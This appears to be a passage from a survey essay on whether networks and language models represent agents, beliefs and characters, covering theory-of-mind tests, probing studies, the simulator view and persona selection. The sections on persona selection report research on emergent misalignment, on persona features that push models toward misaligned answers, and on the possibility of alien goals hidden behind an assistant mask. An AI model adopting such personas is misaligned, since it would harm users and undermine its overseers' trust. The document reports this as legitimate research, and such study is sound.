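These are upper limits, because the beliefs that actually occur may vary in fewer directions. The researchers counted how many directions account for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations. With three, four and five agents, the count was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs, while joint beliefs would have taken 19, 52 and 124 directions. For three agents, the researchers also varied the transformer's width (the number of values in each activation vector) from 60 to 240, and the count barely changed. So the transformer probably didn't separate the agents just because it was too narrow to represent them jointly.

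An observer can update beliefs about each agent separately only if it sees everything the agents exchange. Suppose the clerk tells the courier which depot to visit, but the log leaves out his messages. If she goes to depot B, either he sent her there or she decided to go there herself. Evidence against one explanation makes the other more likely, so the observer has to update its beliefs about the two people together.

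In a test with two agents that had five hidden states each, representing the correct beliefs took 8 dimensions when the record included both agents' outputs, and about 22 when it left out either agent's. Trained networks also used fewer directions with the full record, averaging 16, compared with 27 or 28 with half of it. They used fewer in all ten comparisons. This difference appeared only when the researchers counted enough directions to cover at least 95% of the variation, and was absent at 80%.

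This is a problem for anyone hoping to find equally tidy representations in language models. Stories and news reports leave out most of what people see and say to each other, so a text predictor is usually like the observer who can't read the clerk's messages. Ehrlich and colleagues tested only small transformers trained on artificial data. They think the most important next step is to find such beliefs in pretrained models, where nobody knows the correct beliefs in advance.

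### Why separate parts don't prove that there are agents

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* record with two columns can come from two transducers in a loop. The proof uses the ordinary rule for splitting a joint probability. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two entries for day $t$, then

$$P(x_t, y_t \mid \text{past}) = P(y_t \mid \text{past}) \times P(x_t \mid y_t, \text{past}).$$

The first factor is a rule that produces $y_t$ from everything that came before, and the second produces $x_t$ from the same history and $y_t$. Neither rule uses information from the future, so a transducer with enough memory can carry out each one. When connected, the two transducers reproduce the record exactly.

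The proof doesn't require the record to come from two sources, let alone two agents. For example, we could split a weather station's log into a "rain agent" and a "temperature agent" that respond to each other every hour. Ehrlich and colleagues accept that no yes-or-no test can tell us whether a process consists of interacting agents, and ask instead whether the split is useful. It is useful when both parts are small. An arbitrary split usually saves nothing because the parts need so much memory.

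A network that stores two separate beliefs has therefore divided its data efficiently, and in these experiments the division also matches the two machines that produced the data. But the machines are random automata with no goals, so they are agents only in a weak sense. To show that a separate part of a network represents an agent in a stronger sense, researchers would still have to apply criteria like those in the previous section, such as whether that part's forecasts change correctly when actions have new effects.

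A belief about a transducer's hidden state is also only a belief about some machine that would produce the behaviour, not necessarily the one that does. Ehrlich and colleagues give the example of a help window on a website, which might be run by a person, a look-up table or an AI system.

### Networks built to model agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network designed specifically to model agents. It predicts what simulated agents will do from observations of their behaviour. A character net summarises what the agent did in the past, a mental state net summarises the current episode, and a prediction net combines the two summaries to predict the agent's behaviour. The network's weights contain what all the training agents have in common, which the paper calls a general theory of mind, and a short vector computed for each new agent contains what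 is particular to that agent.

ToMnet represents each agent separately by design. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that when they trained it on agents that could see only part of their surroundings, it implicitly learned that agents can hold false beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) says it generalises well to new kinds of agents but needs a lot of training data. ToMnet isn't designed to copy the agent's inner workings. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes its designers' argument that people don't estimate the activity of each other's neurons either.

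A vector that forecasts well can still mix what the agent wants with what it believes, which makes it hard to work out what the agent would do if only its beliefs changed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, addressed this by giving beliefs and desires separate outputs inside the network. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as food outlets and classrooms. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks. The part that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and a summary of the current walk, so earlier walks can affect the prediction only through the estimates.

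Halfway through the walk, the network picked the right destination 34.4% of the time on combinations of false beliefs it had not been trained on, compared with about 4% for random guessing. A comparison network that received the same training on beliefs and desires, but could bypass them when predicting the destination, was right 28.5% of the time. A hand-built inverse planner, which was given the pedestrians' method of choosing routes, reached 34.0%. By the end of the walk, the planner was right 94.4% of the time and the network 51.9%.

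Doering and colleagues then edited the estimates. When they replaced a pedestrian's preferences with a preference for one category of place, the predicted probability of that category rose by an average of 0.34. When they marked the likely destination as closed, the predicted probability of going there reliably fell.

These edits are an advantage over a single opaque vector, but they provide little evidence about what a network would learn from prediction alone. During training, the simulator gave the network each pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs. Even with this help, the network was poor at detecting false beliefs, with an F1 score of 33.3% for the places that pedestrians believed to be closed. Removing the belief output changed accuracy on the standard tests by less than one percentage point. If beliefs matter so little to the forecast, training on destinations alone would do little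 to make a network learn them.

### Player skill in chess networks

A network trained on chess games can learn something about the players without labels. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million online games. The transcripts gave the moves but not the players' Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength. Knowing a player's skill would help predict the next move, because strong players and beginners often make different moves in the same position.

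A linear probe on the larger network could tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, so the moves themselves account for part of this result. To test whether the network used its estimate, Karvonen added a "skill vector", which points from weak play towards strong play, to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. The table shows how often the network beat the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish.

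| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

For the second row, Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts that the game will continue badly. Adding the skill vector shows that the network could play much better, but its training rewarded accurate prediction rather than good moves.

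Karvonen's network clearly represents player skill, which is a property of an agent but not a goal or a belief. The probe covered only White's skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network represents each player's skill separately.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, looked more closely at how a network imitates a weak player. They used Maia-2, a transformer that takes both players' ratings as input and predicts the move a person with the given rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ratings. The network may predict these mistakes because, at low ratings, it doesn't represent a threat on the board, or it may represent the threat and still predict a move that doesn't address it.

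Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating, which supports the second explanation. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The information needed for the best move was therefore present even when the network was imitating a player who would miss it.

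This result leaves open whether Maia-2 represents what a player believes about the board. A person who predicts that a beginner will lose his queen may think, "The queen is under attack, but he hasn't noticed," which separates the state of the board from the beginner's view of it. Maia-2 represents the attack, but the probes didn't test whether it also represents the beginner's failure to notice. It could have learned only to give threats less weight at low ratings, which would predict the mistakes correctly without representing the player's beliefs.

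In games with hidden information, researchers can test more directly for a model of the opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes to look for an opponent's strategy or secret card in language models' activations, and separately asks the models about the same things. It attributes their weak play to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. Even if a probe can accurately read a model's estimate of the opponent's card, that estimate doesn't help the model play unless it affects the next move.

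## Do language models represent what other people believe?

Karvonen's chess network could learn about the players only from their moves. A language model learns from much richer material, because people often write about what they and others think. Andreas argued in 2022 that using this material helps a model predict text.

### Why prediction rewards guessing at the author

Andreas uses the belief–desire–intention model, in which writing is an action that follows from an intention to communicate. The predictor receives only the words. Suppose a writer begins an article by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the article well, the predictor has to infer what else someone who believes this is likely to believe, even though very few authors in its training data share the view.

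From this, Andreas makes two claims about the language models of the time. The first is that, while predicting text, they sometimes form partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of other people in the text. The second is that these representations influence what the model writes next, much as a person's beliefs influence what they say. The toy encyclopedia supports both claims for a very simple kind of author. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, yet 64% of the articles the trained network generated fitted one of the two consistent sets of beliefs, which is close to the two thirds of authors who held one of these sets.

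Something similar happens with real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the ratings. One of its 4,096 internal values encoded whether a review was favourable, and on film reviews it predicted the reviewer's verdict with 92% accuracy. By fixing this value at its maximum or minimum, the researchers could control whether the network wrote a favourable or unfavourable review.

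A reviewer's verdict is easy to detect because it affects most of what he writes. Language models in 2022 often failed to track anything harder. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continues a text by someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before his mother died. GPT-3 contradicts this by adding that she always made him grilled cheese when he was a child.

### The false-belief test

A character's belief can be harder to represent than an author's, because it may conflict with the rest of the text. The story of the courier and the moved parcel follows the false-belief test, which psychologists introduced in the 1980s. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tests language models with a version in which David puts some wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the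 wine to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities each model gives to "garage" and "fridge".

As with the courier, a model has to keep the facts separate from each character's view of them. The passage never states David's belief, so the model has to infer it from what he did and didn't see.

The test needs a control, because a model that always chose the first location would pass it. In the control, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge". The full set has 192 passages built from 12 templates. Each passage mentions both locations twice, and the order varies, so a model can't succeed by counting words or by choosing the latest location. Half of the passages leave out the word "thinks" and end with David going to get the wine, so the model has to apply his belief without a hint that beliefs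 matter.

### How a model looks up a belief

In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues showed that linear probes can read the beliefs of different agents from a language model's activations. When they changed these activations, the model's performance changed substantially on theory-of-mind tasks, which require reasoning about mental states. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that this kind of work shows what information a model encodes but not how it solves the task.

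Prakash and colleagues looked for the individual steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee", but for Bob it should answer "unknown" because he didn't see her fill it. The researchers worked out how the model answers the question about Carla.

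1. It tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup alongside the tag for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their tags to the last position in the prompt. Attention finds the drink stored with the same tags and retrieves its tag, "second drink".
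4. A few layers later, attention uses this tag to find the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a "lookback". They tested the last two steps by copying in activations from another story, in which Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. If the activations at the last position already contained the answer, copying them into the original run should change the answer from "coffee" to "tea". This happened in all 80 test cases when the researchers copied activations from after layer 56. But if the activations contained only the tag "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions. This happened when the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52.

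If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, then Bob knows about the coffee, and the answer for him should change from "unknown" to "coffee". The model needs another lookback to make this change. It attaches a tag to the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses the tag to retrieve information about the person Bob observed. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell exactly what this information is from stories with only two characters.

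This is an unusually complete account of how a model answers a question about belief, but the stories are very simple. The prompt includes the rules for how characters form beliefs. Nobody changes the contents of a container that someone else has filled, so characters sometimes don't know what a container holds, but they never have a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also works on BigToM, an existing collection of stories about beliefs. They chose models that did well on the task and analysed only questions that these models answered correctly. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 72% of the time on stories without a sentence about who can see whom, but only 31% on stories with one.

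Most of the mechanism isn't specific to beliefs. A model could use the same lookups to work out what Carla put in the cup, and they resemble how models search back through a story for the contents of a box. Only the extra lookback for visibility accounts for the fact that a character's knowledge depends on what he can see.

### Do other social tasks use the same parts?

A model with a general representation of mental states should be able to use it for more than false-belief stories. People also need to reason about mental states to understand irony and hints, which belong to pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared 48 open models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation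 of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did, which suggests that the correlation is not only due to some models being better at everything.

The researchers then looked for shared parts inside 20 of these models. They recorded the activity of each unit (a single number in a layer's output) on stories that require reasoning about a mind and on similar stories that don't, such as one about an out-of-date printed bus timetable. They set to zero the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units, and measured the model's accuracy again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

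Removing the units that differed most reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than the control did. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, theory-of-mind accuracy fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in the control, so most of the loss seems to come from removing units at all. Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that the removal would harm pragmatics more than general language ability, but the data didn't clearly support this.

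In a follow-up on selected models, removing the units hurt entity tracking (following where objects are) about as much as theory of mind. The shared parts may therefore mainly keep track of the people and things in a story. This would fit the lookback mechanism, which is also largely general-purpose bookkeeping. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their evidence for shared "social world models" as suggestive.

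### When the ability appears in training

Rivière and colleagues used the wine story and others like it to find out when models learn to pass the test. They compared two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models and stayed at chance, whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model didn't improve either. The Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did, but only late in the main stage of training, after processing far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

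Even these two models beat chance on false-belief passages only when the last sentence contained "thinks". When the sentence instead described David going to get the wine, they usually chose the fridge, where the wine really was.

The word "thinks" could also mislead a model. In the control passages, David has seen Marta move the wine, so "David thinks the wine is in the" should end with "fridge". Late in training, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly became worse at completing these passages. It may have learned that writers often use "thinks" when someone is wrong. Further training to follow instructions made this model much better at the passages without "thinks" but didn't remove the bias associated with the word.

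The model's answers about Marta were even less coherent. She moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is. But when a passage ended with what "Marta thinks", the model tended to choose the garage, and David's false belief made this error more likely. The model could report where the wine was at the start and the end, and that Marta had moved it to the fridge, but when asked who had put the wine in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David.

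A reader who worked out David's belief from the events would need to know that he had put the wine in the garage. The model often got his belief right but this fact wrong, so it probably relied on cues that usually go with false beliefs. Rivière and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may have overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds.

### Small changes to familiar stories

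Researchers have published so many false-belief stories that a model may just recognise the pattern. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small edits to standard stories that changed the right answer. In one, he made a container transparent, so that a character could see what was inside it. GPT-3 failed on the new versions, and Ullman took this as evidence that it didn't really understand the principle behind the stories.

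Ullman's versions may be in newer models' training data, so for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on the same changes. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can write a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning that the model reads back) before answering. They also tested Claude with this reasoning switched off.

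All of these models passed the standard test. All but Grok-3-mini also got full marks on a harder version, which asks what one character thinks another believes. The modified stories had 14 questions covering seven kinds of change, and answers that came close got half marks. Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without, GPT-5 scored 9.5, and the other two scored 9 each.

In one modified story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels the box "nike shoes" and then reads his own label. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues take errors like this to show that models often have the ability but don't apply it reliably. They argue that training in reasoning mostly makes a model more likely to find an answer it could already reach. On this view, the failures of 2023 didn't show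 that GPT-3 lacked the ability. The gap between Claude's two scores fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because Claude with reasoning switched off isn't the same as Claude before reasoning training.

Every model still failed on two of the changes. One was the transparent container, where GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got none. The other was putting an object on something instead of in it. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest.

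De Haan and colleagues respond that these changes aren't trivial, because a reader has to picture the room to notice their effect. One could also defend Claude's answer, since Adu might go to the chest before looking around. But even if the difficulty is visual, it matters for modelling people, because their beliefs depend heavily on what they can see. Claude's summary also suggests that it recognised a familiar kind of story and missed the detail that made this one different, although such summaries don't always show how a model reached its answer.

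Other results cast more doubt on whether reasoning makes models more robust. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for reworded stories based on the classic false-belief test. "Effort" is how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
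| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, so its average hardly changed. It apparently became more likely to say that people are mistaken, but no better at telling when they are. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement. In the larger model o1, more effort instead raised accuracy on true beliefs, but only from 37% to 49%.

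When de Haan and colleagues published their results in January 2026, models no longer failed the standard stories and handled most of Ullman's changes to them, but they still made mistakes about what a character could see. Newer models may have overcome this too, but the standard stories are now too easy to show whether they have.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model can also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured this with SimpleToM, a benchmark with three kinds of question about each story. In a version adapted to the courier, she picks up a parcel that a thief has emptied and resealed. The questions would be whether she knows it is empty, whether she will deliver it or report the theft, and, if she delivers it, whether that was reasonable.

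Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those that asked for a judgement. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The model therefore systematically chose the wrong answer on the behaviour and judgement questions, probably because it predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do. GPT-oss-20B got only 3.1% of the judgement questions right.

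Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The models may be unable to work out an action from a belief, which is the step that inverse planning reverses. Or they may have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. To test these explanations, the researchers gave the models various kinds of help. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on questions about behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. When they also adjusted a small set of added weights using a related question and its answer, accuracy rose to 69.7%.

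The effect of the reminder supports the second explanation, because Llama could already identify the mental state almost every time. It apparently didn't use that information unless the prompt mentioned it. But about a third of its answers were still wrong after the reminder. Showing Llama a related question with its answer, without changing any weights, raised its accuracy to 66.0% on behaviour but lowered it to 14.0% on judgement. Saxena and colleagues caution that an improvement after such help doesn't prove that the model had all the necessary knowledge beforehand.

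The size of the gap depends on the test. Across the study's three models, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but never exceeded 8.5 points on OpenToM, another benchmark. All three are open models with at most about 20 billion parameters, and the gap may be smaller in the leading commercial models.

The same problem occurs in conversation. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a negotiation over camping supplies in which a model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood, but offers water when given only a general instruction to negotiate. It makes a suitable offer when prompted to consider the partner's mental state.

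Li and colleagues looked for the layers that hold information about speakers' mental states. They ran a dialogue through one copy of a model, inserted its activations from a single layer into a second copy, and asked the second copy about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. Accuracy was highest with activations from the earliest layers. On questions about one speaker's desires, Llama-3-8B reached about 41% accuracy with activations from layer 2 but only 2% with those from layer 24. The researchers conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers.

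A simpler explanation is that the second copy may in effect be reading the dialogue and computing the answers itself. Activations in the first layers are still close to the words, and the second copy is a far more powerful probe than a linear classifier. Prakash and colleagues found the main steps for looking up a belief later, between layers 20 and 56, though in a much larger model.

Li and colleagues then trained the early layers so that the second copy would answer the questions correctly, and report that this improved the model's dialogue in negotiation and persuasion. The improvement is evidence that training can make information about a speaker's mental state easier for a model to use. Because the training used the correct answers about each speaker's mental state, the improvement doesn't show that the model would have learned to represent this information from prediction alone.

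## Does a language model simulate the people it writes as?

A model that negotiates over firewood as a camper has to work out what its partner wants. It also has to give the camper it writes as wishes and a manner of speaking. Many researchers say that the model "simulates" such a character.

### The predictor and its characters

The simulator view separates the predictor from the characters in its text. The pseudonymous writer janus set it out in 2022, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) took it up. On this view, the simulator is the trained model together with the program that draws each next word and adds it to the text. The characters, or "simulacra", exist only while that program runs.

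Language models are often compared to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling stone and a courier looking for a parcel, but they don't include her goal of finding it. Similarly, one predictor can write a scene in which a courier wants a parcel and a thief wants to keep it from her, and the predictor need not share either goal. It can also write a stupid character, so we can infer little about the predictor's abilities from a character's.

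Pre-training gives this view some support, because the predictor's output has no consequences at this stage. Training therefore can't reward the predictor for steering a story, even towards text that is easier to predict. This argument covers only pre-training, since later training often scores whole answers that the model has written.

Saying that a language model simulates a character may mean only that it extends the text word by word. It could also mean that something inside the network computes the character's beliefs and decisions step by step, which is a much stronger claim. Shanahan and colleagues make only the weaker claim and take no position on whether the network represents its characters at all.

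"Role play with large language models" describes a chat model as playing a role, though more like an improviser than an actor who has studied the part. The model starts with a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. The paper illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions and then gives up. The model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Both replies start from the same text, so if the network had settled on one object at the beginning, it should have named the same one twice.

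A model that writes private notes can avoid this by writing the object down, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. Without such notes, many facts about a character, unlike those about a real person, stay open until the text settles them. For example, a simulated courier may have eaten breakfast this morning in one continuation of a story and skipped it in another.

### How later training picks out one character

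Companies train their chat models to play one character reliably, a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already write. In their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one. A careful programmer writes insecure code unasked in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a malicious one does so in 500. A single example of such code changes the odds to 99 × 0.001 against 1 × 0.5, so the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 83%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it, and the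 odds would stay at 99 to 1.

Real models behave in roughly this way. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, disappeared when the prompts in the training examples asked for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

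Researchers have also found traces of such characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misbehaviour was most active, in the pre-training text, on quotes from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

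Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much wider range of characters. They had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each, then averaged the activations over each role's answers. In all three models, the averages differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The normal assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

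Steering the activations along this direction changed the model's stated identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant's end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. They also steered two models that had not yet had chat training. When steered towards the assistant's end, these models more often continued "My job is to" with the work of people such as therapists and consultants. So the assistant seems to draw on helpful people in the pre-training text.

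This is good evidence that models represent *types* of character and that these representations affect what they write. It is weaker evidence for simulation in the bold sense, because a direction for villainy doesn't contain any particular villain's plans or beliefs. The characters are also less stable than people. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message strongly predicted where the next reply would fall on the assistant axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77). Models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Some of this drift may only be a change in tone to suit those messages.

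One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments counts against the idea of a neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a dice problem, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the text, the version of the model without chat training typically gave the two about equal probability. The assistant's preferences apparently affected what the model wrote as the user, which is a problem for anyone who wants a chat model to play other people.

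Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. The network might neutrally simulate characters, with every goal belonging to one of them, or it might have alien goals of its own, with the assistant as a mask. Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps the user talking, even if no character has that goal.

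They also discuss mistakes that no ordinary person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and attribute them to the network's failure to portray the assistant accurately. This may be right, but it makes their theory hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which mistakes would count against it.

### The surface of agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent. They hold that such an agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interaction with its environment. A language model fails the first condition because its output does not keep it in existence, fails the second because its goals come from outside, and partly fails the third. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in tasks structured by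 a purpose but has no purpose of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues agree that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, so the two sides disagree mainly about how useful it is to talk about the characters as if they had them. A story can include everything a courier would say about wanting her parcel without anyone actually wanting it. But Shanahan and colleagues argue that the difference between having a goal and playing someone who has one starts to seem unimportant once the model can send emails.

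To predict a person, a language model needs to write a character who reacts to new circumstances as that person would, whether or not the network itself has anything at stake. A model that had learned only the surface patterns of a courier's messages could write convincing ones for ordinary days, but it would have no good basis for predicting what she would do if she found both of her depots locked.

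### Playing the courier is different from forecasting her

Suppose a company trains a predictor on the courier's log and then uses it to direct a driverless van in her place. Even a perfect predictor of the courier can direct the van badly.

In this version, one depot is busy each week and the other is quiet. The courier finds a parcel with probability 0.75 when she visits the busy depot and 0.25 when she visits the quiet one. Every Monday a dispatcher tells her which depot is busy, and each day she goes there with probability 0.9. The log records where she went and what she found, but not what the dispatcher told her.

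If the courier goes to A on Monday, the predictor should infer odds of 9 to 1 that A is busy, because her choice reflects what she knows. The van gets no call from the dispatcher, so on Monday the predictor gives each depot a probability of one half, and the program happens to draw A. The record now begins with "goes to A", as it would for the courier, so the predictor again infers odds of 9 to 1. But this choice was random, so the odds should still be even.

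The van then finds nothing at A. An empty visit is three times as likely at the quiet depot, so the odds that A is busy should fall to 1 to 3. The predictor instead multiplies its odds of 9 to 1 by 1/3 and gets 3 to 1. It therefore sends the van back to A with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Each return to A multiplies the odds by 9, and finding nothing there divides them by only 3, so the predictor becomes more confident that A is busy after each empty visit.

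| Empty visits to A in a row | Predictor's probability that A is busy | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, in Pearl's sense. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact (which depot is busy), $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The two ways of updating are

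$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a) .$$

The second leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the source of the unjustified 9 to 1. The action still appears in the last factor because the meaning of an empty shelf depends on which depot the van visited. After one empty visit, the corrected predictor sends the van back to A with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

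Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert they modelled knew the best arm and pulled it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. They ran each rule three times, for twenty rounds per run. With ordinary conditioning, one run found the best arm, one mostly pulled a wrong arm, and one pulled a single wrong arm 19 times and got five payouts in total. Each losing pull of that arm doubled the model's odds that it was the best arm rather than any given rival, because the pull multiplied the odds by 6 and the loss divided them by 3. When the model treated its actions as interventions, all three runs tried several arms and then settled mainly on the best one.

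The delusion doesn't affect pure forecasting. If the predictor writes out a thousand imaginary weeks for the courier, generating both her visits and what she finds, it is right to condition on every entry. A should be the busy depot in nine out of ten of the imaginary weeks that begin there, as in the real log. The delusion arises when the model generates the visits but the results come from the real world.

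In a chat, a language model can develop a delusion by treating its own statements as evidence about facts it hasn't observed. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu because it has to say something. In the training text, people who said such things had usually seen the menu, so the model takes its own sentence as evidence that cheeseburgers are available. The same inference is harmless in fiction, since writing that a café serves cheeseburgers makes it true in the story. Ortega and colleagues state formally that conditioning on an action is correct when the action causes the hidden fact. The delusion also matters little when the conversation already contains most of the relevant facts.

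The remedy is hard to apply to a model that has only read other people's text. In the training method that Ortega and colleagues propose, the learner acts, then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done in the same position. The learner's penalty depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. A fixed log doesn't contain the expert's responses to the learner's actions. If the learner goes to B on a day when the courier went to A, the log doesn't show what the courier would have done next from B. A log from another week, when she did go to B, won't help, because the dispatcher may have told her something different that week. More logs of the same kind don't solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues described as open in 2021.

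### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers have tested how well models reproduce the behaviour of real people. In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 further trained on over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants it hadn't been trained on better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment it predicted them better than the models psychologists had designed for the task. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or added a third option.

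Centaur's main score measures how well it predicts a person's next choice given the person's actual earlier choices, so it can do well by continuing a pattern. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that it doesn't share people's limits. In their tests it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could produce reaction times of a millisecond. A model of human memory should get worse where people do, even on tests it wasn't trained on.

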